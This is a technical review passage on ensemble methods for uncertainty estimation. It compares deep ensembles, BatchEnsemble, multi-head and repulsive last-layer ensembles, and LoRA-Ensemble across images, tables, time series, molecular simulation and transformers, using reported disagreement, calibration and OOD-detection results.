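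On rotated, brightened and vertically shifted images, Hydra+ also came closer than Hydra to the teachers' overall distribution of mutual information. But the distributions can be similar even if Hydra+ and the teachers are uncertain about different images. The diversity term pushes the heads' weights apart regardless of where the teachers disagree, and heads with different weights can still make the same predictions.

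Ferianc and Rodrigues add that with only about five teachers, their students captured hardly any uncertainty, whatever the settings. Park and colleagues used four teachers in their image and language tests, so those tests may underestimate how well Hydra can reproduce a larger ensemble.

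## Experiments that measure disagreement between members

The diversity term in Hydra+ keeps the heads' weights apart, but an ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on how much its members' predictions differ. Studies of diversity therefore measure differences in predictions, weights or both.

### Label disagreement, prediction variance and weight similarity

Label disagreement is the share of test inputs for which two members rank different classes first. It is easy to interpret but depends on accuracy. Two members that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on at most 20% of them, and only if they never err on the same image. At 64% accuracy the limit is 72%. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, divide label disagreement by the error rate to make networks of different accuracy comparable. They also derive the disagreement that unrelated errors would produce.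 For ten classes and two networks of accuracy $a$, it is

$$2a(1-a) + \tfrac{8}{9}(1-a)^2,$$

or 18.9% at $a = 0.9$. Even separately trained networks stayed below this level, so their errors overlap more than chance would predict.

Prediction variance uses the probabilities instead of the top-ranked class. It is the variance of $p_k$ across the members, averaged over the classes and the test inputs. The two measures can rank the same pairs of members differently:

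| Members' predictions | Top-ranked class | Prediction variance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | Different | 0.1600 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | Different | 0.0100 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) | Same | 0.0225 |

Weight similarity is usually measured as the cosine of the angle between two members' weight vectors, each of which lists all the weights in one network. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

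Two members can compute the same function even when the cosine between their weight vectors is low. For example, a network with two hidden units computes $\max(x_1,0)-\max(x_2,0)$ if its input weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and its output weights are 1 and −1. Swapping the two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, but the cosine between the old and new weight vectors is −0.5. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) gives such symmetries as a reason not to measure diversity by the distance between weights.

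A high cosine between weights can also be misleading. Suppose two linear heads choose between two classes by the sign of a score, with weights (1, 0.14) and (1, −0.14). Their cosine is 0.96. If the second feature is zero throughout the training data, the heads agree on every training example but choose opposite classes for an input with features (0, 1).

### Deep ensembles: separate starts against samples around one solution

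Fort and colleagues asked why different random starting weights are enough to make a deep ensemble work. On CIFAR-10, they trained two small convolutional networks, with 64% and 71% accuracy, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. They compared networks trained from separate starts with snapshots saved during a single run, and with new networks sampled around one trained solution. They drew these samples by stepping in random directions, by applying dropout, and from two Gaussian distributions fitted to the run's recent weights. One Gaussian treated every weight as independent, and the other captured the main directions in which the weights varied together.

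Networks trained from different random initializations had nearly orthogonal weights and made clearly different predictions. Networks sampled around a single trained solution could be far from it in weight space and still predict almost the same labels. The sampled networks disagreed more mainly when they were less accurate, and at a given accuracy they disagreed less than separately trained networks did. This difference in disagreement was larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with stronger networks, than on CIFAR-10.

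The contrast was also clear on OOD images. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between five predictions on SVHN, after training on CIFAR-10.

| Source of the five predictions | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with joint directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

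Separate starts gave about 2.5 times the divergence of the next best method. The ratios are safer to use than the values, which may not be comparable with mutual information from other studies because the paper's formula sums the members' divergences without dividing by K.

Fort and colleagues traced curved paths between solutions along which the loss stayed low and accuracy was nearly constant, while the predictions changed. Two networks can therefore compute different functions even when a low-loss path connects them. Gillis and Trappenberg summarize the usual explanation, which is that separate runs reach distinct solutions with barriers of high loss between them. Those barriers exist along a straight line between two solutions, but not along the curved paths.

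Sharing a starting point reduced diversity even when all the weights could change afterwards. In one test, a ResNet-18 was trained for three learning-rate cycles of 50 epochs each, a procedure meant to find several solutions in one run. Solutions from different cycles were less diverse than networks trained from separate starting points, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But two GPU runs with the same starting weights and batches still ended with slightly different predictions, presumably because of rounding.

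### BatchEnsemble: two studies with opposite results

Wen and colleagues measured the same error-adjusted label disagreement between one member of a four-member ensemble and the other three. They trained ResNet-32 networks on 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of CIFAR-10. With all the data, BatchEnsemble's diversity was between those of a dropout ensemble and a deep ensemble. With half the data or less, it was about the same as the deep ensemble's. The dropout ensemble was no more diverse with 20% of the data than with all of it, although less data should leave a model less certain.

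The paper attributes the remaining gap on the full dataset to the limited expressiveness of rank-one changes. This is only a partial explanation, because the same changes allowed as much disagreement as a deep ensemble when data were scarce.

The paper also shows individual members' predictions on selected CIFAR-10 images, where BatchEnsemble members disagree in much the same way as separate networks. This is weaker evidence, because the images came from a set on which a single network was confidently wrong and the ensemble was right, and predictions are likely to vary on such images.

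The 2020 paper analyzed diversity in the members' predictions but did not compare their weights, although Zamyatin and colleagues state that it analyzed neither. In their own study on MNIST, they measured both, using four-member ensembles of a small fully connected network with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. They tested the ensembles on ordinary MNIST, a corrupted version, and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST.

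BatchEnsemble members almost never predicted different labels on any of the three sets, and the cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1. The deep ensemble's members had dissimilar weights and disagreed substantially. Agreement on ordinary MNIST alone would be weak evidence that members are similar, because accurate networks mostly predict the same correct labels. Agreement on Fashion-MNIST is stronger evidence, since none of the labels the members can predict is correct there and nothing in the training data requires them to choose the same one.

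The near-identical weights are surprising given the reported starting values. If every entry of $r_k$ and $s_k$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected cosine between two members of a large layer is roughly

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r]^2\,\mathbb{E}[s]^2}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{1}{1.25^2} = 0.64.$$

The members must therefore have moved much closer together during training, although each had its own loss and no term rewarded similarity. Another possibility is that the implementation differs from standard BatchEnsemble, in which every member has its own scaling vectors. The paper describes member 0 as a "shared base path" and the other three as perturbed. Recording the cosine throughout training would help distinguish these explanations. With the random signs that Wen and colleagues used, the expected cosine at the start is 0.

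The amount of data per weight cannot explain why the two studies differ. The MNIST network has about 53,000 parameters for 60,000 training images, and under Wen and colleagues' account such a small network should show little diversity. But the ResNet-18 that Zamyatin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has more than 200 parameters per training image, and its members also barely disagreed. Starting values remain a better candidate, and the results on industrial parts, where members disagreed strongly, also suggest this.

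#### Scaling within each convolution filter

Zamyatin and colleagues also measured disagreement in the variant that gives each 3 × 3 filter grid its own rank-one matrix (kernel-wise scaling in the table). All the ensembles have four members.

| Measure | Channel scaling | Kernel-wise scaling | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.952 |
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
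| CIFAR-10: mutual information | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10: accuracy | 0.547 | 0.521 | 0.575 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10: ECE | 0.308 | 0.275 | 0.206 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10: mutual information | 0.008 | 0.039 | 0.176 |
| SVHN: AUROC | 0.888 | 0.911 | 0.924 |
| SVHN: mutual information | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.277 |

Mutual information rose four- or fivefold, but from a very low level, and reached only 16% to 27% of the deep ensemble's. On CIFAR-10, total entropy rose by 0.036 and mutual information by 0.008, so nearly four fifths of the increase came from members that were individually less sure rather than from disagreement between them. The split was similar on the other two test sets. The better calibration therefore comes mostly from the members' lower confidence, which a method that needs less computation, such as temperature scaling, can also provide on familiar images.

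### Heads trained on their averaged output

For heads on a shared backbone, the choice of loss directly affects diversity. Lee and colleagues found that training separate networks on their averaged output lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 66.5% with separate losses to 65.8% with averaged logits and 62.8% with averaged probabilities. For AlexNet on ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies were 59.9%, 56.6% and 49.8%. Smaller gradients do not explain the drop, because Lee and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by K to offset the 1/K factor from averaging.

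They did not measure disagreement in these experiments but inferred the loss of diversity from the equal gradients at the members' outputs. Separate networks can still turn these into different weight updates, but linear heads on one backbone cannot. Let $A_k$ be the weights of head $k$, $h$ the shared features, $q$ the prediction from the averaged logits and $e_y$ the vector with a 1 for the true class. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, one step is

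$$A_k \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)A_k - \frac{\eta}{K}(q-e_y)h^\top.$$

The last term is the same for every head, so it cancels from the difference between any two:

$$A_j - A_k \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)(A_j - A_k).$$

This equation does not depend on the data. Any remaining differences between the heads are therefore shrunken versions of the differences in their random starting weights, and they don't measure what the model has failed to learn. Separate losses correct each head for its own mistakes, but linear heads on fixed features still move toward the same solution because the loss is convex. Keeping such heads different requires an additional term in the objective.

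### Penalties on weights and on activations

A simple way to make heads differ is to penalize the cosine similarity between their weights. Gillis and Spadon did this for linear heads on frozen features from a small CIFAR-10 network. One minus the average absolute cosine rose from 0.037 to 0.981, so the heads became nearly orthogonal. This doesn't necessarily make their predictions differ more. For example, adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes a head's direction but shifts all its logits equally, which leaves the softmax output unchanged.

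Applying the weight penalty to the first layer of two-layer heads had no visible effect. On MNIST, prediction variance was 0.000124 without the penalty and 0.000117 with it, and the AUROC on unseen digits was 0.888 and 0.887, respectively. The second layer could undo the separation that the penalty created in the first.

Their alternative acts on activations. Each head first turns the shared features into a small embedding, a list of D numbers, and then into logits. For N training inputs, the centered embeddings of all K heads form a matrix $Z$ with N rows and KD columns, and the penalty is

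$$\Omega_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{KD}\Bigl\|\frac{1}{N}Z^\top Z - I\Bigr\|_F^2.$$

The matrix $Z^\top Z/N$ holds the covariances of the embedding entries. The penalty pushes each entry's variance towards 1 and the covariance between different entries towards 0, both within a head and between heads.

The paper's main results come from ensembles with K = 10 on the small network, which had about 81% accuracy on five of the CIFAR-10 classes. The other five classes and SVHN served as OOD images. The paper computes AUROC from mutual information for the ensembles and from the maximum softmax probability for the single network.

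| Model | Prediction variance (× 1,000) | ECE | AUROC, unseen classes | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with weight penalty | 0.054 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 9.27 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.14 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The reported rise in variance from 0.05 to 9.3 and fall in ECE from 0.135 to 0.090 are measured against heads with the weight penalty, not a plain last-layer ensemble. Those heads were worse calibrated than a single network. The covariance penalty closed 45% of the ECE gap between them and the deep ensemble, but only 35% of the gap between the single network and the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble still had 2.4 times the prediction variance and less than half the ECE of the heads with the covariance penalty.

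The added disagreement also did not fall mainly on unfamiliar images. Detection worsened on both OOD sets, and the covariance-penalized heads had the lowest AUROC in each column. Similarly, on MNIST, the penalized heads had about twice the prediction variance of a deep ensemble, but a higher ECE (0.009 against 0.004) and a lower AUROC on Fashion-MNIST (0.978 against 0.992).

The penalty was more useful on stronger backbones. With 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18, it raised AUROC from 0.843 to 0.858 on OOD images similar to CIFAR-10 and from 0.892 to 0.912 on dissimilar ones, compared with the weight penalty. ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.008. On a Wide ResNet-28-10, AUROC on dissimilar images rose from 0.922 to 0.946, but ECE worsened slightly, from 0.029 to 0.034. Gillis and Spadon conclude that restored diversity improves detection only if the features are good. On frozen features from a small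 language model, the penalty lowered AUROC on related but unseen topics from 0.773 to 0.752.

With ResNet-18, the penalty made disagreement a better score for detecting OOD images, but no better than the single network's maximum softmax probability. That probability scored 0.859 and 0.909 on the same images, practically the same as the 32 penalized heads. A nearest-neighbor detector, which compares an image's features with those of the training images, did better than both, at 0.887 and 0.934.

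More disagreement was not always better. When the penalty on the ResNet-18 heads was eight times as strong, their embeddings became even more diverse, but AUROC fell to 0.765 and 0.833.

### Choosing the inputs on which heads should disagree

Another approach is to push the predictions apart only on chosen inputs. Steger and colleagues adapted the repulsive updates of D'Angelo and Fortuin, measuring the similarity of two heads by their predictions $f_j$ and $f_k$ instead of their weights:

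$$\kappa(f_j,f_k) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|f_j(X_{\text{rep}})-f_k(X_{\text{rep}})\|}{\nu}\right).$$

Here $X_{\text{rep}}$ is a batch of repulsion samples, and $\nu$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The heads learn the correct labels from training images and learn to differ from each other on the repulsion samples.

One experiment used ten linear heads trained on a frozen Wide ResNet-28-10 to compare several kinds of repulsion samples. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over ten runs. The detection score is entropy for the single network and mutual information for the other methods.

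| Model | ECE in % | AUROC: Tiny ImageNet | AUROC: Places365 (scenes) | AUROC: textures | AUROC: SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 6.83 | 0.828 | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.840 |
| Heads, no repulsion | 3.64 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.856 | 0.859 |
| Heads, repulsion between weights | 3.60 | 0.826 | 0.788 | 0.857 | 0.859 |
| Heads, repulsion on training images | 6.38 | 0.571 | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.458 |
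| Heads, repulsion on Tiny ImageNet | 4.05 | 0.826 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.943 |
| Heads, repulsion on shuffled patches | 3.68 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.902 | 0.861 |
| Deep ensemble, K = 5 | 1.73 | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.839 | 0.823 |

Repulsion between weights had almost no effect, as expected if the heads' weights can move apart without changing their predictions. Repulsion on the training images was harmful. Its AUROC on SVHN was 0.458, which means the heads usually disagreed more about familiar images than about house numbers. On CIFAR-10, it gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.45 on textures, scenes and Tiny ImageNet, and raised ECE from 0.97% to 5.73%.

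This seems to conflict with the covariance penalty's results, since that method also uses only training images and yet helped on strong backbones. The results may differ because repulsion separates the heads' predictions, while the covariance penalty separates their embeddings. Pushing predictions apart on images that have a right answer works directly against the classification loss. Uncorrelated embeddings can still lead to the same confident answer, so heads can agree on familiar images while relying on different features.

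Repulsion worked best with auxiliary OOD images. Repulsion on Tiny ImageNet improved detection of scenes, textures and house numbers, even though none of these were used for repulsion. It hardly improved detection of Tiny ImageNet itself, possibly because the frozen features don't separate those images from CIFAR-100. If so, feature collapse would limit any linear head.

Shuffled patches are a substitute that needs no outside data. The method cuts training images into pieces and rearranges them, which destroys the shapes that identify the class. For models trained on CIFAR-100, this helped with scenes and textures. For models trained on the similar CIFAR-10 dataset, the same patch setting lowered AUROC from 0.926 to 0.779 on SVHN and from 0.898 to 0.821 on CIFAR-100 images, though it improved ECE on familiar images.

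The repulsive heads beat the deep ensemble at OOD detection on CIFAR-100, but the deep ensemble was more accurate (83.3% against about 80.5%) and had less than half the ECE. Mutual information was also a poor detection score for the deep ensemble, since a single network's entropy did better on three of the four OOD sets. Most of the heads' improvement in ECE over the single network appeared without repulsion. Retraining the last layer may account for this improvement, and retraining a single head would have tested that.

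Steger and colleagues also tested whether disagreement distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones. They trained on ordinary digits mixed with artificial digits that fit several labels, then used mutual information to separate the ambiguous digits from OOD images. AUROC was 0.939 for a deep ensemble and 0.962 for heads without repulsion. It rose to 0.995 when the repulsion samples were handwritten characters from another collection, and to as much as 0.991 when they were shuffled patches. In this test, the added disagreement was on the OOD images, as intended, though these were fairly easy to tell from digits.

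#### Agreement on clean images, disagreement on blurred ones

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, use blurred training images in place of OOD data. Their networks are spiking networks, whose units communicate through on-or-off pulses and can save energy on specialized hardware. The task is to classify land use in satellite images. Five small heads with a hidden layer share a frozen backbone and minimize

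$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}(\text{clean images}) - 0.3\, I(\text{blurred images}),$$

where $I$ is the heads' mutual information. Each image in a batch has a 30% chance of being blurred, and blurred images do not count towards the label loss.

The alteration was chosen by measuring how five separately trained networks reacted to several candidates. Rotating the image by 90 degrees or cutting out part of it left the ensemble fairly confident. Strong blur raised the networks' mutual information from 0.023 to 0.288 while preserving the rough layout of the scene. The method needs no auxiliary OOD images, but its design relied on a deep ensemble to show where disagreement arises naturally.

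The objective consistently improved OOD detection over the same heads trained on labels alone. On two collections of aerial photographs, three separately trained backbones with five heads each matched or beat a deep ensemble of five complete networks, with about 38% fewer parameters and 40% fewer backbone evaluations. Part of the three-backbone ensemble's diversity comes from its separate backbones, so the result does not show that heads on one backbone can replace five networks.

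Blurred images also differ from OOD images in that their labels remain correct, since a blurred river is still a river. Rewarding heads for disagreeing about blurred images may help to flag images from an unfamiliar source, but it may also reduce accuracy on images that are merely out of focus. Li and colleagues observed a similar trade-off when they trained a network to be uncertain about outliers. Using auxiliary images that belong to none of the classes instead reduces this conflict, but someone has to collect them, and they help only if they resemble what the model will later encounter.

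## Results on tables, time series, molecules and transformers

In published tests on tables and time series, BatchEnsemble performs about as well as a deep ensemble, although Zamyatin and colleagues found that it performed close to a single network on images. On pretrained transformers, it usually performs about as well as a single network or worse. The type of data cannot explain all of these differences, because the networks, the starting values and the meaning of "deep ensemble" also differ between fields.

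### BatchEnsemble on small tables

Blørstad and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble with a deep ensemble, a dropout network and a single network on five tables and two time series. The smallest table covers 442 diabetes patients, and the largest covers 48,842 people in a census. For the tables, every network had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained for 500 passes over the data. Both ensembles had ten members. For BatchEnsemble, they repeated the batch for every member, computed a separate loss for each member, and initialized the scaling vectors with random signs.

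The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble performed similarly on ordinary test data. BatchEnsemble had the best accuracy, NLL and Brier score on the census table, which is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. On California housing prices the two had the same error, and the deep ensemble had a slightly better NLL. Most methods tied on the other three tables, but those ties are weak evidence that the methods perform equally well. The diabetes and breast cancer test sets have only about 90 and 114 cases, and in the paper, two methods count as tied when their standard errors overlap.

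To test distribution shift, all rows with an extreme value (the top or bottom 2.5%) in either of a table's two most influential numerical features were moved from the training set to the test set. If the two features are independent, these rows make up about half of the shifted test set. Under this shift, BatchEnsemble was best on every measure for the census table. On a table of vowel sounds, both ensembles had better ECE and Brier scores than the other two methods.

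BatchEnsemble saved less storage than in wide image networks. For California housing, a single network has 1,410 parameters, BatchEnsemble has 3,704 and the deep ensemble has 14,100. With only 32 units per layer, the ten sets of scaling vectors and biases have more parameters than the shared weights.

### Equal error with unequal disagreement

Blørstad and colleagues conclude that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles on uncertainty, but their results are less uniform when the uncertainty is split into parts. The table gives the epistemic part, measured as variance for the first two datasets and as mutual information for the others.

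| Dataset | BatchEnsemble: ordinary / shifted | Deep ensemble: ordinary / shifted |
|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.001 / 0.073 | 0.001 / 0.386 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.001 |
| Census income | 0.007 / 0.009 | 0.027 / 0.031 |
| Breast cancer | 0.016 / 0.015 | 0.007 / 0.009 |
| Vowel sounds | 0.009 / 0.026 | 0.007 / 0.017 |

On shifted California data, the deep ensemble's members disagreed more than five times as much as BatchEnsemble's, yet both ensembles had a root-mean-square error of about 0.18 (prices are scaled to run from 0 to 1). This is possible because of an identity for squared error:

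$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-y)^2}_{\text{average member error}} = \underbrace{(\bar\mu-y)^2}_{\text{ensemble error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

The ensemble's squared error is about 0.18² = 0.032 in both cases. The average squared error of a member is therefore about 0.032 + 0.386 = 0.418 in the deep ensemble and 0.032 + 0.073 = 0.105 in BatchEnsemble, or root-mean-square errors of roughly 0.65 and 0.32. The deep ensemble's members were far off on the extreme rows, as was the single network, whose error was about 0.54. The members' errors went in different directions and mostly canceled. BatchEnsemble's members were more accurate and more alike, so averaging reduced their error less.

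More disagreement was not clearly better here. Ideally, the average variance would equal the squared error of 0.032. BatchEnsemble's total variance was 0.111, over three times too large, and the deep ensemble's was 0.417, about 13 times too large. If the excess were the same on every row, it would add 0.26 to BatchEnsemble's NLL and 0.82 to the deep ensemble's. The deep ensemble still had the slightly better NLL, so its excess variance is probably concentrated in a small number of rows. That would be useful for flagging those rows, but an average over the test set cannot confirm it.

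The single network had the best interval coverage on the shifted California data, despite its large errors. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their predicted intervals, so a few very bad predictions hardly affect it, however large their errors.

Disagreement, measured by mutual information, was higher for BatchEnsemble than for the deep ensemble on breast cancer and vowel sound data, but only about a quarter as high on shifted census data. No single factor converts one method's disagreement into the other's, so a threshold chosen for a deep ensemble would need to be set again for BatchEnsemble.

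Blørstad and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Zamyatin and colleagues because convolutional networks already reuse each filter across the image, which might make it hard for members to diverge. They acknowledge that this does not explain the near-identical members on MNIST, where the network had no convolutions. Thuy and Benoit also found strong disagreement between members in a convolutional LeNet-5, which is evidence against the explanation. Like Blørstad and colleagues, they used random signs, which again suggests that the starting values explain the difference. Starting the vectors at right angles to each other worked no better than random signs.

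One of the paper's smaller experiments varied how many of the final layers used BatchEnsemble scaling in a ten-layer network trained on a synthetic function with many local peaks. Results were best with scaling in all ten layers and significantly worse with fewer than eight. In this test, members that shared their early layers exactly, as heads on a shared backbone do, lost part of the benefit.

### A recurrent version for time series

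A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes what it has read. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common design in which small sublayers called gates decide how much of the state to replace. Blørstad and colleagues apply BatchEnsemble scaling to all three weight matrices of a GRU and call the result GRUBE. With one row per member in each matrix, the update gate $Z_t$ and the new state $H_t$ are

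$$Z_t = \sigma\bigl((([X_t, H_{t-1}]\circ R_z)\,W_z)\circ S_z + B_z\bigr), \qquad H_t = (1-Z_t)\circ H_{t-1} + Z_t\circ \tilde H_t.$$

Here $X_t$ is the current input repeated for every member, $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tilde H_t$ is a proposed new state that the network computes using a separate set of scaled weights. Each member carries its own state forward, so the effect of a small difference in scaling can grow over the series.

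The network takes 12 values as input and forecasts the next five. To forecast beyond the first step, each member draws a value from its predicted Gaussian, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats. The spread over 2,000 such paths includes the uncertainty that accumulates over the five steps.

GRUBE had the lowest error and NLL on both series, monthly US electricity production and daily minimum temperatures in Melbourne. The deep ensemble was a close second on error and had the best interval coverage on the temperature series. GRUBE used 10,790 parameters, while the deep ensemble used 55,380. Applying the scaling to only one or two of the three matrices gave less reliable results.

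The electricity series has only 397 values, about 80 of them for testing, so small differences in its results mean little. The paper splits uncertainty into components only for the tabular data, so it is unclear how much of the spread in GRUBE's forecasts comes from disagreement between members.

### TabM and accuracy on 46 tables

Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (2024), in *TabM*, tested weight sharing on far more data, using 32-member ensembles on 46 tables with between 1,800 and 723,000 training rows. They built their method in steps, which separates several effects that most comparisons mix together.

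Gorishniy and colleagues began with 32 separately trained networks. Results improved when they trained the networks side by side and stopped them all when the ensemble did best on validation data, instead of stopping each network at its own best point. Results improved again when they replaced the separate weights with BatchEnsemble. They attribute this second gain to regularization, because sharing weights keeps the members from fitting noise in the table.

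They then removed scaling vectors. A version that kept only the first vector, which scales the input features, did slightly better than full BatchEnsemble, while a version that dropped only that vector did worse. The final TabM keeps all the vectors but initializes all but the first to 1. Members therefore start with different scalings of the input but otherwise identical weights, and the later vectors can diverge during training. Blørstad and colleagues used much smaller networks and found no reduced set of vectors that consistently matched the full set.

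TabM did not test uncertainty. It reports root-mean-square error, accuracy and AUROC between the classes, but no NLL, ECE or OOD test. Its members were weak and overfitted individually while their average was strong. This is indirect evidence that they differ, because averaging can reduce squared error only by as much as the members disagree, by the identity above. These results don't show whether the members disagree more on unfamiliar rows. Nine of the tables would suit a test of this because they have realistic splits, such as training on earlier data and testing on later data.

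### Energies and forces in molecular simulation

The last-layer ensembles of Schäfer and colleagues predict atomic energies and forces in place of slow quantum calculations. They train with the Gaussian NLL that deep ensembles use for regression, but apply it to all heads together. Its mean is the average of the heads, $\bar\mu$, and its variance is their spread:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

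If the heads collapsed onto one function, $\sigma^2$ would approach zero and any remaining error would make the loss very large. Minimizing the loss therefore forces the heads to disagree by about as much as their average is wrong. Because their spread has to cover all expected error on the training data, including any noise, it no longer represents epistemic uncertainty alone.

The paper scores uncertainty with a relative log-likelihood. Assigning every prediction the same uncertainty, equal to the overall error, scores 0%. A score of 100% would require knowing the size of each error. A negative score is worse than using the constant uncertainty. The paper compares against a last-layer Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the final-layer weights of one trained network. It does not compare against full deep ensembles.

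| Dataset | Energy: Laplace | Energy: heads, energy loss | Energy: heads, energy and force loss | Forces: heads, energy loss | Forces: heads, energy and force loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short peptide | −1.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Water | 22.5 | 49.8 | 51.1 | 15.9 | 43.8 |
| Barium titanate | 41.5 | 73.8 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 69.3 |
| Ionic liquid | −77.5 | 64.8 | 74.1 | −41.6 | 59.6 |
| Amorphous carbon | −16.4 | 31.7 | 21.0 | −9.4 | 5.4 |

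Heads trained on energy uncertainty beat the Laplace approximation on all five energy datasets. However, this training reduced accuracy on two of them. The average force error rose from 42 to 68 meV/Å for the peptide and from 6.6 to 13.9 meV/Å for barium titanate.

Good energy uncertainty did not guarantee good force uncertainty. Two of the force scores in the fourth column are negative, even with a separate correction factor fitted on validation data. In the ionic liquid, the heads were overconfident about boron and fluorine atoms but not about the rest, and a single factor cannot correct that. Adding force uncertainty to the loss removed this problem and raised the force score on every dataset, although the energy score for barium titanate fell from 73.8 to 21.4. Even then, the force score for amorphous carbon was barely above the constant.

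The ionic liquid also shows feature collapse in practice. The Laplace approximation assigned low uncertainty to some very low-density structures on which the network made large errors. Retraining only the last layer with the energy NLL worsened the score from −77.5 to −137.6. Retraining the whole network raised it to 65.6, about the same as for heads trained from scratch. The backbone had apparently mapped the unusual structures to nearly the same features as ordinary ones, so only changing the backbone could separate them.

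#### Starting from a pretrained model

Training with force uncertainty is slow, so Schäfer and colleagues added heads to a trained model and then fine-tuned on energies and forces. They tried four types of heads: random heads, heads trained on overlapping subsets of the data, heads sampled from the Laplace approximation, and heads already trained on energy uncertainty.

Fine-tuning only the last layer left the first two almost unchanged and was unreliable for the others. Fine-tuning the whole model gave positive energy and force scores for every combination of start and dataset, except for the energy score of the subset-trained heads on the peptide. Heads already trained on energy uncertainty came closest to full training from scratch. The paper recommends that someone with only an ordinary pretrained model sample heads from the Laplace approximation and then fine-tune the whole model.

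These results favor shared backbones more than most image results do, and the loss is a likely reason. It trains the backbone to learn features that predict where errors will be large, which a classification loss on separate heads does not do. But the gain applies to errors of the kind found in the training data, because the loss does not make the heads disagree about a material unlike any in that data.

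### Low-rank updates to a pretrained transformer

Transformers split an input into pieces, such as image patches or parts of words, and use attention layers to pass information between them. Most users start from a pretrained transformer and adapt it, often with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, give each member its own LoRA addition to the frozen pretrained matrix $W_0$:

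$$W_k = W_0 + B_k A_k,$$

where $B_k$ has only $r$ columns and $A_k$ only $r$ rows. For a 768 × 768 matrix and $r = 8$, each member needs 12,288 numbers, compared with 1,536 for BatchEnsemble and 589,824 for a separate matrix. The method changes the four matrices in each attention layer and also gives each member its own output layer. $A_k$ starts at random and $B_k$ at zero, so every member begins with exactly the pretrained attention weights.

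The weights of two rank-$r$ LoRA members differ by a matrix of rank at most $2r$. The difference between two BatchEnsemble members can have full rank, but each entry is a multiple of the corresponding shared weight. If a shared weight is zero, it therefore stays zero in every BatchEnsemble member, whereas a LoRA member can change it.

The main experiments used 16 members and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the results on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a set of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions.

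| Model | CIFAR-100: accuracy in % / ECE / NLL | HAM10000: accuracy in % / ECE / NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.6 / 0.145 / 1.181 | 84.1 / 0.139 / 1.138 |
| Single network with LoRA | 79.6 / 0.014 / 0.671 | 83.2 / 0.085 / 0.569 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 73.4 / 0.093 / 0.978 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 68.8 / 0.102 / 1.093 | 76.8 / 0.064 / 0.651 |
| Separately fine-tuned networks | 79.8 / 0.100 / 0.745 | 85.8 / 0.105 / 0.536 |
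| LoRA-Ensemble | 82.5 / 0.035 / 0.587 | 88.0 / 0.037 / 0.342 |

LoRA-Ensemble had the best accuracy and NLL on both datasets. This does not show that it beats a deep ensemble, because the separately fine-tuned networks all started from the same pretrained weights, and only their output layers had different starting values. The paper reports that LoRA members disagreed more than these networks did, but there was little to make those networks differ.

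A single network with LoRA also achieved much of the improvement in calibration. Its ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.014, lower than that of any ensemble in the table, and it detected SVHN images better than the 16 fine-tuned networks (AUROC 0.859 against 0.748). LoRA-Ensemble had an AUROC of 0.899. These AUROC scores use the maximum softmax probability, so they do not test disagreement between ensemble members. Temperature scaling, with the best temperature tried for each method, nearly removed the ECE gap on CIFAR-100, leaving LoRA-Ensemble at 0.018 and the fine-tuned networks at 0.019. LoRA-Ensemble still had the lower NLL, at 0.557 against 0.718.

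The last-layer ensemble kept its backbone frozen, while the single network adapted all its weights to CIFAR-100. The ensemble's lower accuracy therefore reflects the frozen features at least as much as the shared backbone. A single linear head on the same frozen features would have been the right control.

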